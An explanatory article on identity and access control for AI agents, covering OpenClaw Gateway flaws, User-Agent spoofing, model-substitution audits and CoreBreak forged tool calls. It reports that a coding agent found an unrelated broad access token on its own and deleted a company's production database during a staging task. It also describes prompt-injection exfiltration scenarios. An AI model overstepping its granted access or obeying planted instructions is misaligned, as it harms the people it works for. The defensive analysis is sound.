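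According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-26316* (2026), a companion advisory, the webhook accepted a loopback request even with the wrong password. The flaw affected only people who had enabled the plugin and exposed the webhook through a proxy.

OpenClaw's first fix removed the loopback exception and required the configured password, according to OSV's *GHSA-xc7w-v5x6-cc87* (2026). For installations that had never set a password, however, the code kept a fallback heuristic that used loopback and proxy signals to decide whether to accept a request. CVELogic's *OpenClaw* (2026) describes the later fix, which made the password the only check and required one once someone configures the plugin's server address. Removing the shortcut took two fixes because several code paths could accept a request.

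Another flaw came from trusting forwarding headers. In the versions that OSV's *CVE-2026-35656* (2026) covers, remote callers could write these headers to look like loopback clients and so avoid a login check and a limit on repeated attempts. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* documentation now tells operators to make the proxy overwrite the headers instead of adding to them. The Gateway also doesn't treat a loopback request as local if it carries a forwarding header, so a caller who adds one can only lose the advantages of being local.

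### Identity headers from a trusted proxy

OpenClaw also has a "trusted-proxy" mode, in which the proxy authenticates the user and puts the user's name in a header. The Gateway accepts this header only from addresses on a list of trusted proxies. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53832* explains how this check failed when the proxy ran on the same machine as the Gateway. The operator had to put 127.0.0.1 on the list, but every other program on the machine also connects from 127.0.0.1. Any local program that could reach the Gateway's port could therefore put an operator's name in the header and get that operator's access.

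The design assumed that only the proxy could reach the port, but nothing in the configuration stated this. Since version 2026.5.18, the Gateway refuses identity headers from loopback addresses by default. An operator with a proxy on the same machine has to turn on a setting called allowLoopback, which on its own seems to bring back the old exposure. SecureLayer7 recommends also requiring a header that other local programs can't easily forge, such as a signed statement from the proxy.

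GitLab's *GHSA-rggc-m335-3wvj* (2026) includes OpenClaw's position that installed plugins and "intentional local execution surfaces" remain trusted unless they cross a separate boundary. That is reasonable for a laptop on which one person runs programs they chose, but less convincing when an agent on the same machine runs commands. A stranger's message may have influenced those commands, and they come from 127.0.0.1 like everything else run locally.

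### Web pages and local services

A stranger's code can also reach the loopback address through a web browser. A page can contain a script that contacts other addresses, including 127.0.0.1, unless the browser blocks the attempt or asks the visitor first. Because the browser runs on the visitor's machine, the local service receives a connection from its own machine, even though somebody else wrote the page that initiated it. The browser is a confused deputy, much like Hardy's compiler.

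Browsers normally stop a script from reading another site's reply, but the request may already have taken effect by then. They also let scripts open WebSockets, which are lasting two-way connections, to other sites. The service itself has to decide whether to accept a connection, and two headers can help it decide.

The browser sets the *Origin* header to the site whose page started the request, and the page's script can't change it. A service can use Origin to refuse browser requests from pages on unknown sites. The header doesn't identify the person, and it proves nothing about requests from other programs, which can set it to any site.

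The *Host* header shows only which name the client used for the server. Checking it helps against *DNS rebinding*, in which the owner of a website changes its DNS entry to point to the visitor's own machine. The browser still treats the replies as coming from the same site, so it lets the page's script read them. The Host header still contains the website's name, so a local service that accepts only its own names can refuse the request.

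Checking that the Origin and Host headers match isn't enough to stop DNS rebinding, because both contain the attacker's domain name during the attack. OpenClaw has a setting that falls back on the Host header when checking a page's origin, and its documentation classifies the setting as dangerous.

OSV's *GHSA-5wcw-8jjv-m286* (2026) describes a March 2026 flaw in OpenClaw, whose Gateway, in trusted-proxy mode, skipped the Origin check for requests that arrived with proxy headers. A page on an untrusted site could have the visitor's browser connect through the proxy, which would attach the visitor's identity. In the confirmed case, the page obtained administrator access and read the Gateway's configuration, which contained sensitive information. The proxy had identified the visitor correctly, but the visitor hadn't asked to connect. OpenClaw now checks the origin of every WebSocket connection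 from a browser, with or without proxy headers.

### Lists of servers an agent may contact

Companies also use hostnames to limit where an agent can send data. An *outbound allowlist* names the servers that the agent may contact, and the network blocks the rest. This stops the agent from sending a file to an unknown server. But many customers often share one server, and the hostname doesn't identify whose account a request will use.

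Suppose Dana's company allows her agent to reach a file-storage service because the company keeps its contracts there. A stranger can open an account with the same service. If planted text leads the agent to upload a contract to the stranger's account, the connection still goes to a permitted server, so the allowlist doesn't block it.

The policy would have to name the account as well as the server. For example, the enforcement point could remove any credential from each outgoing request and attach the company's own, so that the agent can't choose the account. Encryption normally prevents the enforcement point from reading requests, so the company would need to route the agent's traffic through a proxy that can decrypt it. This is more work than keeping a list of hostnames, and the proxy would hold valuable secrets.

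Allowing access to a hostname doesn't limit which operations an agent can perform there. In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, with one request to the API of its hosting provider, Railway. PocketOS also managed its web domains through Railway, and Railway's *Public API* documentation gives the same server address for managing domains and storage. An allowlist that let the agent reach that address to change a domain would also have allowed the deletion.

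### "Staging" and the PocketOS deletion

Software teams usually keep separate copies of a system, called *environments*, for different purposes. Customers use *production*, while developers try out changes in *staging*. People can tell from the names where it is safe to make mistakes, but the names restrict a program only if something enforces them.

The first-hand accounts of the deletion come from PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and from Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it was doing a routine task in staging when it found that some credentials didn't match, and it tried to fix this by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage at Railway. It searched for an access token and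 found one in an unrelated file, which Crane had created to add and remove web domains. The agent used the token to send a delete command, and Railway's API deleted the production volume, which Crane says took nine seconds.

Crane then asked the agent for an explanation. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would be "scoped to staging only" and had not checked whether environments shared the volume. This reply, which Crane and the press called a confession, is weak evidence of what happened inside the model, because a language model asked for reasons writes new text, in this case after the event. Neither account explains how the agent came to use the production volume's identifier. The guess does fit the events, though, and whatever led to the command, the recorded text of it contained a token and a volume identifier but no environment.

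The word "staging" was supposed to keep the agent away from live data, but it appeared only in the team's plans and the agent's input, so Railway's API could not check it. The API verified the token, confirmed that it covered the volume, and ran the command as it would have for a deployment script.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that every one was "effectively root". Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the broadest access available. He conceded that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the job needed. Railway's documentation supports Abdelwahab on limiting tokens by environment. The table applies the documentation's description of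 each token type to this case.

| Token the agent might have found | What it reaches | Could it have deleted the production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything its owner may use, in all workspaces | Yes. This is the type it found. |
| Workspace token | Everything in one workspace | Yes, if production was in that workspace |
| Project token for production | One environment of one project | Probably, since the limit covers the place and not the operation |
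| Project token for staging | One environment of one project | No |

Crane's complaint about operations still seems fair. The domains probably belonged to the live service. If so, he needed a production token, and a project token for production could probably have deleted the volume too. Railway also offers tokens whose permissions a user approves one by one, but it designed them for outside applications that act for a user. Someone who wanted a simple token that could only change domains apparently had no good choice.

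The damage also depended on how the request was made. When a user deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, Railway kept the data for 48 hours in case the user changed their mind, but deletions through the API were immediate. A Railway employee confirmed this difference to another customer in a support thread titled *Postgress volume lost*. That customer had lost data on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion.

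PocketOS first restored a three-month-old copy and rebuilt bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* quotes Crane's message of 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). The delay makes this kind of mistake much less damaging, but the token still has the same permissions, and the delay can't undo the copying or leaking of data.

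Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reported a similar case that followed in July. Another agent, running Claude Opus 5, mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database, and backups saved only part of the data. The problem apparently persisted with the newer model, though two incidents are too few to show how often it happens.

### Replacing location with credentials

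A policy that uses an address to recognise a program can use an authenticated *workload identity* instead. The platform that runs the program issues it a short-lived credential, and the program proves with a secret key that the credential is its own. A server can then check which program is calling, even through a proxy, provided that the proof arrives unchanged. At lab1, this check would replace the source address and the DNS lookup. It wouldn't show that Alice had asked for the command, so she would still have to authenticate separately.

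Somebody has to run the service that issues these credentials, register each program and handle renewals. If the service fails, programs that depend on it stop working, because a server that fails closed will refuse them. This may well be worth the trouble for a company with hundreds of services, but for one person with an agent on a laptop, a random password that the software generates during installation is more realistic.

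OpenClaw mostly takes the simpler route. It creates a token during setup and requires it even from local clients, and the Gateway refuses connections if no valid authentication is configured. But the token gives whoever holds it full operator access. The Gateway can't limit a caller who presents it to narrower permissions, so it can't give one local program with the token less authority than another. OpenClaw advises running separate gateways for parties that don't trust each other, which means more software to maintain.

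The Gateway still automatically approves a new device that connects directly over loopback, while devices elsewhere on the network need somebody's approval. Users of Tailscale, a private networking service, can also sign in to the control page without a token. The Gateway looks up the owner of the caller's address through the local Tailscale software and compares it with the identity in the header, which is much more reliable than using the header alone. In earlier versions, according to GitLab's *GHSA-hff7-ccv5-52f8* (2026), tokenless login also worked on routes it was never meant for. OpenClaw warns that tokenless login assumes a trustworthy host, and tells operators to turn it off if untrusted code may run there.

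Access should depend on a credential that works in only one environment, rather than on the environment's name. An agent working in staging gets a staging token, so its request to delete a production volume fails even if it has confused the two environments. The harness also has to keep the agent away from files that contain other tokens, because a narrow credential offers little protection if the agent can find a broader one. PocketOS's agent wasn't given the token it used, but found it by searching.

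Limiting each token to one environment means more tokens to create, store and replace, and it complicates jobs that need two environments, such as copying test data from one to the other. A team can handle such a job with a separate credential that expires when the job ends, but someone has to set it up each time. Railway's newer server for AI agents removes some of this work by letting users sign in through a browser and choose which workspaces and projects the agent may reach. It uses short-lived tokens that are never stored in a file. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, so Abdelwahab's claim that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong. A Railway project can also contain both staging and production, so limiting access by project may not stop an agent working in staging from reaching production.

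## User agents, display names and other names a client gives itself

A server usually has nothing to check a user agent against, because the client writes the whole value. Display names on messaging services have a similar weakness, since users choose them and can change them at will. A server can check a hostname against a directory, although the directory is sometimes wrong.

### What the User-Agent header is for

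Browsers, search-engine crawlers and AI agents all request web pages using a protocol called HTTP. *HTTP Semantics*, the RFC Editor's standard for this protocol, says client programs should normally send a User-Agent header with their name and version. The header can also name important components. For example, "CERN-LineMode/2.15 libwww/2.17b3" in the standard names an early browser and the software library it used.

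Servers use the User-Agent header to trace compatibility problems to particular programs, to adapt replies to a program's limitations, and to count which browsers and operating systems people use. These uses still work if a client occasionally gives a false name. For example, a news site might send simpler pages to an old phone browser that can't display the usual ones. A modern browser that claims to be the old one would get a simpler page, which harms nobody.

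The standard discourages programs from using each other's names, but it allows a server that receives a borrowed name to assume that the user wants the reply meant for the named program. That is sensible when the name affects only the format of a page. If the server also uses the name to decide whether the caller may see the page at all, the same assumption gives access to any caller that sends an accepted name.

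HTTP has a separate procedure for access decisions, which doesn't use the User-Agent header. A server that requires authentication replies with status 401 and a challenge, and the client repeats the request with credentials in an Authorization header. The name of status 401, "Unauthorized", is confusing because the missing step is authentication. If the credentials are valid but don't cover the page, the server should answer with status 403.

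The standard also defines a From header, in which the operator of a crawler can leave an email address in case the crawler causes trouble. Servers shouldn't use this address for access control, because anyone who sees the request can read it, and it often ends up in logs. The same reasoning applies to an unusual user agent, since anyone who finds it in a log can copy it.

Some services require the User-Agent header anyway. API Evangelist, which catalogues the published specifications of web services, counts 71 providers whose specifications mention it, usually as a requirement. Requiring the header may help a provider identify whose software is causing problems, but a caller can comply by sending an invented name.

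### A user agent that worked as a password

In 2013 the security researcher Craig Heffner reported that several home routers skipped the login that protects their settings for one particular user agent. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, describes the problem in *D-Link routers authenticate administrative access using specific User-Agent string* (2013). The router's web server processed any request with the right User-Agent value without checking whether the caller had logged in, so the caller could do anything an administrator could.

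The flaw affected eight D-Link models and probably three sold under the Planex brand. CERT/CC couldn't establish who had added the shortcut. A third company, Alpha Networks, may have built the routers for both brands, so the shortcut could have been added at several points in the supply chain.

In effect, the value was a very poor password, because anyone who found it in the software of one affected router could use it on the others. Owners probably didn't know it existed, and changing the real password didn't protect them. Testing the login page wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the page could refuse every wrong password while the value still gave access.

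D-Link's routers had administration from the internet turned off by default, and CERT/CC scored the flaw at 8.3 out of 10 on the assumption that an attacker was on a nearby network. INCIBE's *CVE-2013-6026* (2013), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw the maximum score of 10 and records that attackers used it in October 2013. The higher score seems right for customers of at least one internet provider, which CERT/CC had some evidence had supplied vulnerable routers with remote administration turned on.

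### User agents in cloud policies

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, lets administrators set conditions on the user agent in access policies, using the key aws:UserAgent. Such a policy names the input, but the input still has no trusted source. AWS warns that callers can supply any value, so administrators shouldn't use the key to keep unauthorized parties out. AWS does allow them to use it, after testing, to admit only certain client applications. This could work for callers who cooperate, such as employees who might otherwise run an outdated program by mistake.

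An older edition of AWS's *IAM JSON Policy Elements* included a riskier example, a sample policy that let a user manage access keys (the credentials programs use to call AWS) if the user agent matched the name of a fictional company's client. The name alone wouldn't have let a stranger in, because the user still had to authenticate. But any user with this policy could set that name as the user agent in any program, so the condition restricted only people who didn't try to get around it.

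In a newer edition, AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements*, the same sample checks a tag on the user's account that gives their job category. A caller can't create this tag by writing a header, but the company must control who may edit tags, or users could change their own job category to gain access.

The shortcut still attracts administrators. One asks on an AWS forum, in *IAM policy only allowed from Cloudshell?*, how to let people run database commands in CloudShell, AWS's browser-based command line, but block them on the company's own machines, even if they have valid keys. The administrator had noticed CloudShell's name in the user agent and wondered whether someone could fake it. Clients can fake the user agent, and a reply quotes AWS's warning.

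The effect of a false or missing name depends on how the administrator writes the condition. API Gateway, an AWS service for publishing programming interfaces, makes a user agent available to the policy only if the caller sent one. When the value is missing, a condition that requires a match is false, and a condition that requires a mismatch is true. The table applies this logic to a made-up client called ReportTool.

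| Policy statement | Effect if the caller sends no user agent | How a caller can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Allow if the user agent is ReportTool | Grants nothing | Claim to be ReportTool |
| Allow unless the user agent is ReportTool | Grants access | Claim to be anything else, or send nothing |
| Deny if the user agent is ReportTool | Denies nothing | Claim to be anything else, or send nothing |
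| Deny unless the user agent is ReportTool | Denies access | Claim to be ReportTool |

The two "deny" statements follow the narrowing rule, under which an unverified signal may only remove permission. A caller who gets around them still needs another statement that allows the request. The last version is better when the header is missing, because it fails closed.

Microsoft's advice comes closer to the narrowing rule. Its Conditional Access service decides whether people may sign in to a company's applications, and one condition it can use is the device's platform, such as Windows or Android. Microsoft explains that the platform comes from unverified information the device provides, such as its user agent. Microsoft therefore advises administrators to use the condition to block access, or to combine it with a check by Intune, its device-management service, that the device complies with company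 rules.

How well even a block works can depend on the other access rules. Suppose a company blocks all unsupported platforms, as Microsoft recommends. It requires Windows users to have a compliant laptop but lets macOS users sign in with only a password. A thief with an employee's stolen password tries to sign in from a Chromebook.

- If the thief's browser reports its real platform, the company blocks it.
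- If it claims to run Windows, the thief has to prove that the laptop is compliant and fails.
- If it claims to run macOS, the password is enough.

The thief can choose which rule applies, so the policy is only as strong as its rule for macOS. Okta sells sign-in software, and its guidance *Device platform security* warns that attackers may use a false user agent to target the least restrictive rule. Okta recommends requiring a registered device, a check of the device's condition or a second proof of identity, with a final rule that denies everyone else.

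A registered device can offer better evidence than a platform name. On iOS, Android and macOS, Conditional Access recognises a device by a certificate it received at registration. The check fails for legitimate users who browse in private mode or turn off cookies, and a contractor with her own unregistered laptop would need some other way to sign in. Accepting any device that identifies itself as a Mac would be easy to set up but would also let the thief back in.

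### Display names in agent allowlists

An agent that takes instructions through chat services needs to know whose messages to act on. OpenClaw, the agent program from the previous section, lets its operator list the permitted senders. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ASTELD* that the design choices that made OpenClaw accessible to non-technical people also created its most serious vulnerabilities. They mean the chat interface and the open marketplace for add-ons, but the sender allowlists fit the same pattern, because most people find it more natural to enter "alice" than a nine-digit account number.

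*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) examined 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. It traced 13 of them to allowlists that identified senders by details the senders could change. Those 13 belong to a group of 35 advisories about messaging services, which matches the total for February. By mid-April there were 119 such advisories, so the full number of these bypasses may well be higher.

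Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, gives each user a permanent identifier and a display name. OpenClaw's access check accepted a match on either one. If an operator listed "alice", meaning the user with that identifier, anyone on the same chat server could pass the check by changing their display name to "alice", which required no special rights. The developers had deliberately accepted display names for convenience, without considering that other people could take the same name.

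Only one person can hold a Telegram username at a time, but they can give it up, and someone else can then claim it. If an operator listed @alice to admit a friend and the username later changed hands, the unchanged list would admit the new owner instead. The same problem occurs when a hostname moves to another machine.

OpenClaw's tests treated the flaw as correct behavior. One test checked that a group message got through when the operator had listed its sender by username, and it passed. After the fix, the same test passes only if OpenClaw blocks the message.

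OpenClaw fixed the problem for both services by comparing only permanent identifiers. On its own this would have broken existing Telegram lists, so OpenClaw added a repair command that looks up the account number behind each username on Telegram and stores it. The lookup still relies on the username. If Alice gave hers up and someone else took it before the operator ran the repair, the list now contains the new owner's number, and that person keeps access even after changing names again. Confirming the numbers with the people concerned would be safer.

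Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the repeated mistake to how OpenClaw was organised. It connected to 15 messaging services through separate adapters, and each adapter's developer decided independently which field identified a sender. The researchers argue that a single shared function would have prevented all 13 bypasses. It plausibly would have, if its developer had checked which identifier was permanent on each service. A shared function that accepted display names would have spread the mistake to every adapter.

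Permanent identifiers are also reliable only if the message is genuine. The same group of 35 includes ten advisories about webhooks that failed to verify incoming requests, much like the BlueBubbles plugin. An attacker who can insert a fake message can put Alice's real account number in it. Even in a genuine message, the number shows only which account sent it, not whether a thief has taken over the account or who wrote the text Alice is forwarding.

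Names are still useful for display. A settings page could show "alice" next to her account number, so that the operator can read the list while the software compares the numbers.

### Permissions that a client claims

Some clients send a server a list of their permissions along with a name. *Scopes* are labels for the permissions attached to a credential, such as reading or sending mail, and a client often lists the scopes it wants when it connects. Suppose Dana's agent has a token that covers only reading, but its harness requests both reading and sending. The server should check the request against the scopes recorded for the token and grant only reading. If a developer uses the client's list instead of that record, a client with any valid token can get any permission by listing it.

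A client can still use its list to ask for less than its token allows. If the token covered both reading and sending, a harness that only needs to summarise mail could ask for reading alone. This helps only if the agent can't reconnect with a longer list.

AWS keeps claims about the caller separate from values in the request. The condition key aws:PrincipalTag refers to tags on the caller's identity, while aws:RequestTag refers to tags that the caller sends, for example to label a new server. An administrator can use aws:RequestTag to limit which labels people may apply. These tags are not evidence of the caller's job or team, because the caller wrote them.

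### Signed requests from automated clients

API Evangelist points out that a false user agent was tolerable when it only distorted visitor statistics. It matters more now that websites use the user agent to decide whether an AI agent may read their content.

Web Bot Auth is an attempt to replace the self-chosen name with cryptographic proof. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a standard that the IETF published in 2024 for signing selected parts of a web request. In outline, it works like this:

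1. The company that operates an agent creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
2. For each request, the company's software combines selected parts, such as the name of the site, with a creation time and an expiry time. It signs the result with the private key.
3. The software sends the request with the signature and a list of the signed parts. A header called Signature-Agent tells the site where to find the public key.
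4. The site obtains the public key and assembles the same parts from the request it received. It then checks that the signature matches and hasn't expired.
5. The site looks up what its own policy allows this operator to do.

Signing the site's name stops a dishonest site from passing the request on to another site as if it were new. Parts of the request outside the signature are not protected. If the signature covers only the site's name and the times, someone who obtains the headers could attach them to a request for a different page on the same site until the signature expires. The DPoP standard for access tokens has a similar gap.

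Step 5 is a separate decision because anyone can create a pair of keys, including the operator of a malicious crawler. The signature lets the site recognise an operator reliably, but the site still has to decide whether to grant it access. A newspaper might let one company's agent read full articles, limit another's to headlines, and refuse a third, even though all three sign their requests correctly.

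An operator may also use one key to act for many people. Suppose Dana's agent asks an online shop to change the delivery address on her account. The signature shows which company operates the agent, but the shop still needs evidence that Dana authorized the change.

Signatures are less helpful when the program runs on the customer's computer. Suppose a company sells a cheap subscription that customers may use only through the company's app. If the app contains a signing key, a determined customer can probably extract it and use it in another program. The company can still authenticate the customer and limit their usage, which may be enough to control its costs. Proving which program sent a request would require special hardware or much tighter control over the customer's machine.

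API Evangelist describes Web Bot Auth as early work, so a site that refused all unsigned automated requests today would probably shut out many legitimate crawlers. A more realistic policy for now is for the site to give extra access to known operators whose signatures it has checked. It can still use the User-Agent header to turn away unwanted crawlers that give their real names.

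## Model identity and agent identity

When Dana's agent asks an online shop to change her delivery address, a signed request can show which company operates the agent. The shop may still want to know which model it is dealing with, a question that can mean four different things. The first row of the table covers the model's *weights*, the numbers it acquires in training, which determine how it responds.

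| Question | Answer in Dana's case | Bearing on permission |
|---|---|---|
| Which weights produced the output? | One version of one language model | Normally none |
| Which harness runs them? | One version of the operator's agent software | Normally none |
| Which operator is responsible? | The company that runs the agent | The shop may accept some operators and refuse others |
| For whom does the agent act? | Dana | Settles whose account the agent may change |

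Changing the answers one at a time shows which ones matter. If the operator moves the agent to a different model or a new version of the harness, Dana still has the right to change her address, and her agent can still do it for her. But if the agent keeps its model and harness and starts working for somebody else, it should lose all access to Dana's account. The operator also matters, because the shop may have an agreement with one company and have banned another for abuse.

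The weights and the harness affect how likely the agent is to make a mistake or follow planted instructions. That can be a reason to limit what it does, but it has no bearing on whose account it may use.

### Asking a model for its name

A model can't look up which weights it runs on. It produces its name as it produces any other text, from patterns learned in training and from the words in its input. Developers usually train a model to give the right name, and operators can put a name in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the harness places before the user's request. But the training text contains the names of many other models, and a model sometimes gives one of those instead.

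Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, tested 27 models and found that seven misidentified themselves. They also collected public reports of the problem, including one in which Google's Gemini-Pro, responding in Chinese, identified itself as Baidu's Wenxin. The misidentified models' writing differed considerably from that of the models they named, so Li and colleagues attributed the errors to hallucination rather than copying. The difference makes simple relabelling unlikely, but a model trained partly on a rival's answers could learn to give the rival's name without adopting its style.

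The problem persisted. *Just Ask* (2026) reported that 11 of 41 models claimed to come from the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. Some models named different developers depending on how they were asked.

Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, tried harder to mislead the models by hiding questions about identity in stories, unrelated tasks and pictures, and by following up when a model avoided answering. Across 16 models, the share of conversations in which the model directly claimed a false identity ranged from 0% to 82%. The rate fell from 61% to 11% between an older and a newer version of Kimi, and from 74% to 14% between an older and a newer version of Qwen. These figures don't measure how often models misidentify themselves in ordinary use, but they are relevant to access control because an attacker can also choose the wording.

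Results are better for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four of them gave the right model family in 314 of 320 trials. But none gave its exact model name, so a policy that depends on the version couldn't use the answer.

An operator can also deliberately change how a model identifies itself. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, gave Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models a one-line system prompt saying they were Meta's LLaMA. All three then identified themselves correctly much less often.

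### Whether a provider runs the model it sells

Many harnesses access their model over the internet through a provider. The harness requests a model by name and receives text, but the text doesn't prove which model wrote it. A provider can save money by answering with a cheaper model, and a reseller between the customer and the developer has the same incentive.

Cai and colleagues tested several ways to detect this. One was *model equality testing*, which sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks statistically whether the two sets of answers could have the same source. When they took a fifth of the answers from a *quantized* copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, no more often than it would for an honest provider. Looking for identical answers didn't work either, because even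 with random sampling turned off, the outputs of various providers never exactly matched those of a local copy across 100 prompts. A dishonest provider can also recognise common test questions and send only those to the real model.

Newer audits do better. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, use obscure facts at the edge of a model's knowledge:

1. The auditor asks the genuine model for obscure numbers and keeps the questions that it answers the same way each time, even if the answer is wrong.
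2. The auditor asks those questions again and calculates an upper limit, p₀, for how often the genuine model departs from its earlier answers.
3. The auditor puts the questions to the suspect service. If k of its n answers differ, the auditor works out how likely k or more differences would be at a rate of p₀, and raises an alarm if the probability is below 5%.

This method detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price class, and it raised no false alarms in 16 trials without substitution. Fang and colleagues then checked 28 endpoints (separate model services) on six resale platforms. They flagged seven, six of them sold as Claude models, although two of the seven were close to the threshold. Detection is harder when a reseller substitutes the model for only some requests. In simulations, the share of requests that had to be substituted for the method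 to catch the reseller 95% of the time ranged from 15% to 55%, depending on the pair of models.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for smaller shares. The auditor needs a copy of the claimed model's weights, which rules out most commercial models. Each answer gets a score:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √ΣVₜ

Here sₜ measures how unlikely the token at position t is under the claimed model, and Hₜ and Vₜ are the mean and variance of sₜ for tokens drawn from the model at that position. Answers from the genuine model should mostly score near zero. The auditor adjusts for differences in the provider's settings, then counts the answers that score above 3.

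With 200 requests, this audit wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When a provider replaced 10% of answers, the audit caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. But it never caught the provider in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. A company that has tested only one of the two releases would especially want to detect that substitution.

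It is harder to establish how often providers cheat. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) audited 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers with LLMmap, a tool that compares a service's answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 matched a different model from the one advertised. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

That percentage may be too high. In four of the eleven cases, the tool identified a larger or newer model than the one sold, which a cheating seller would have little reason to provide. In a controlled test by Zhang and colleagues, the tool's false-alarm rate was only 3%. But when Fang and colleagues varied the system prompts and settings, as an honest reseller might, the tool raised false alarms in 19 of 30 trials. Fang and colleagues had an interest in this result because they were comparing the tool with their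 own method, but the gap between the two rates is large.

An endpoint that matches the model it names may still perform differently from the official service. All three resellers' endpoints for Gemini 2.5 Flash matched that model, yet they averaged about 37% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 83.82% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish the cause from these scores. A company that relied on tests of Google's service would have greatly overestimated the resellers' accuracy on these questions.

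### CoreBreak and tool calls without a model

In August 2026 the researchers Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented a group of flaws they call CoreBreak, which let attackers run an agent's tools without a model calling them. The Hacker News (2026) reported that agent software from AWS, Google and Vercel accepted data formatted as a tool call, or a forged approval of one, without checking that it came from a genuine model turn. In several cases the model never ran, so its system prompt and safety training couldn't block the attack.

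The attacker needed a different kind of access in each case.

| Software | What the attacker needed | What the software accepted | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's managed AgentCore harness | An authenticated connection to the service | A tool call in the last message of the caller's request | AWS's servers now reject tool calls that callers write |
| Google's Agent Development Kit for Python, confirmation step | A way to alter or add events in the agent's session history | A forged approval for a tool | Version 2.5.0 compares the approval with the original call, including the tool's name and inputs |
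| The same kit, in an optional mode for resuming work | A way to submit events as a user | A tool call in a user's message | Version 2.5.0 rejects such calls |
| Vercel's harness packages for Codex and OpenCode | Malicious code already running in the agent's Linux sandbox, with at least one outside tool available | A request from a process whose command line contained an approved program's path | Versions 1.0.29 and 1.0.28 require a one-time authorization for the exact tool and input that the model requested |

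The possible damage depended on the agent's tools, and an attacker gained nothing from an agent without sensitive ones. The advisories don't address whether anyone exploited the flaws in a live system before the fixes.

The software treated the form of the data, or the path in a command line, as evidence of where a request came from. Vercel's check had much the same weakness as a User-Agent header check, because a program in the sandbox could pass it by including the right text in its command line.

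AWS fixed its managed service but left a similar shortcut in Strands, an open-source library for building agents. If the latest message in the history contains a tool call, Strands runs it without calling the model. This is dangerous only if an untrusted caller can write or change that history. Ingber and Ivgi say AWS told them that preventing this was the customer's responsibility. AWS now advises developers in its documentation to build the history from their own records. The advice is workable but protects only applications whose developers follow it. Strands also has a narrower mechanism that restores a tool call the agent itself saved before an interruption, so it may not need the broader shortcut to resume work.

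Vercel's one-time authorization shows that a model requested a particular operation, but not that the user wanted it. For example, the call that sent out Dana's contract came from a genuine model turn and would have passed the check.

### Limiting a dangerous tool to evaluated models

The case for using model identity in an access policy is strongest for tools that can do serious harm. Suppose Priya's company spends a month testing how often different models delete the wrong table or follow planted instructions. One model does well, and the company allows only that model to use the deletion tool. This seems reasonable. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards, also recommends adding an agent's model, version and capabilities to its identity so that services can take account of risk.

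An agent's capabilities can matter for safety even without an attacker. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical doctor's agent that can read only text. It signs in to a medical portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials and recommends a diagnosis after missing a specialist's video assessment. If the portal had a record of this limitation, it could have prompted a person to review the video.

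Priya's company should record the exact version of the model it tested, including how it was quantized. It should also record the harness, the system prompt and the available tools, because the test results depend on them too. A name like "latest" isn't enough, because the provider can change which model it refers to.

Information about the model's version must also come from a trusted source, and neither the model's own answer nor the provider's label is good enough. Cai and colleagues consider *attestation* by a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator can't secretly alter. In outline, the hardware computes and signs a fingerprint of the software and weights it has loaded, and the customer compares this with the fingerprint of the version it expects.

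Attestation doesn't have to slow a model down much. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without the protection. With 64 requests at once, the protection reduced output from 971 to 943 tokens a second, or just under 3%. With one request at a time, it reduced output by about 15%. They didn't measure the large models that many agents use, which need several chips. The customer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the provider has to offer attestation and make the right fingerprints available.

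The attestation must cover the computer that handled the request. Otherwise a provider could attest one server that runs the claimed model and send some of its traffic elsewhere. When the provider upgrades the model, the old evaluation should no longer count, so the deletion tool would stop working until the company has tested the new version. That could be inconvenient if the provider retires the old version at short notice, but the agent could keep its less dangerous tools in the meantime.

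If D(x) is the decision on the other declared properties, m is the attested version and E is the list of evaluated versions, the rule becomes:

permit only if D(x) permits and m is in E.

The model's identity can restrict access here but can't grant it. Millions of people can use the same model, including anyone who wants to attack the company. If using an evaluated model were enough to get permission to delete a table, all of them could delete it.

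An unverified model name wouldn't be enough here, because a caller could give an approved name while using an untested model to delete tables. Until the model's provider offers attestation, the company could run the model on its own machines or require a person to approve each deletion, regardless of the model.
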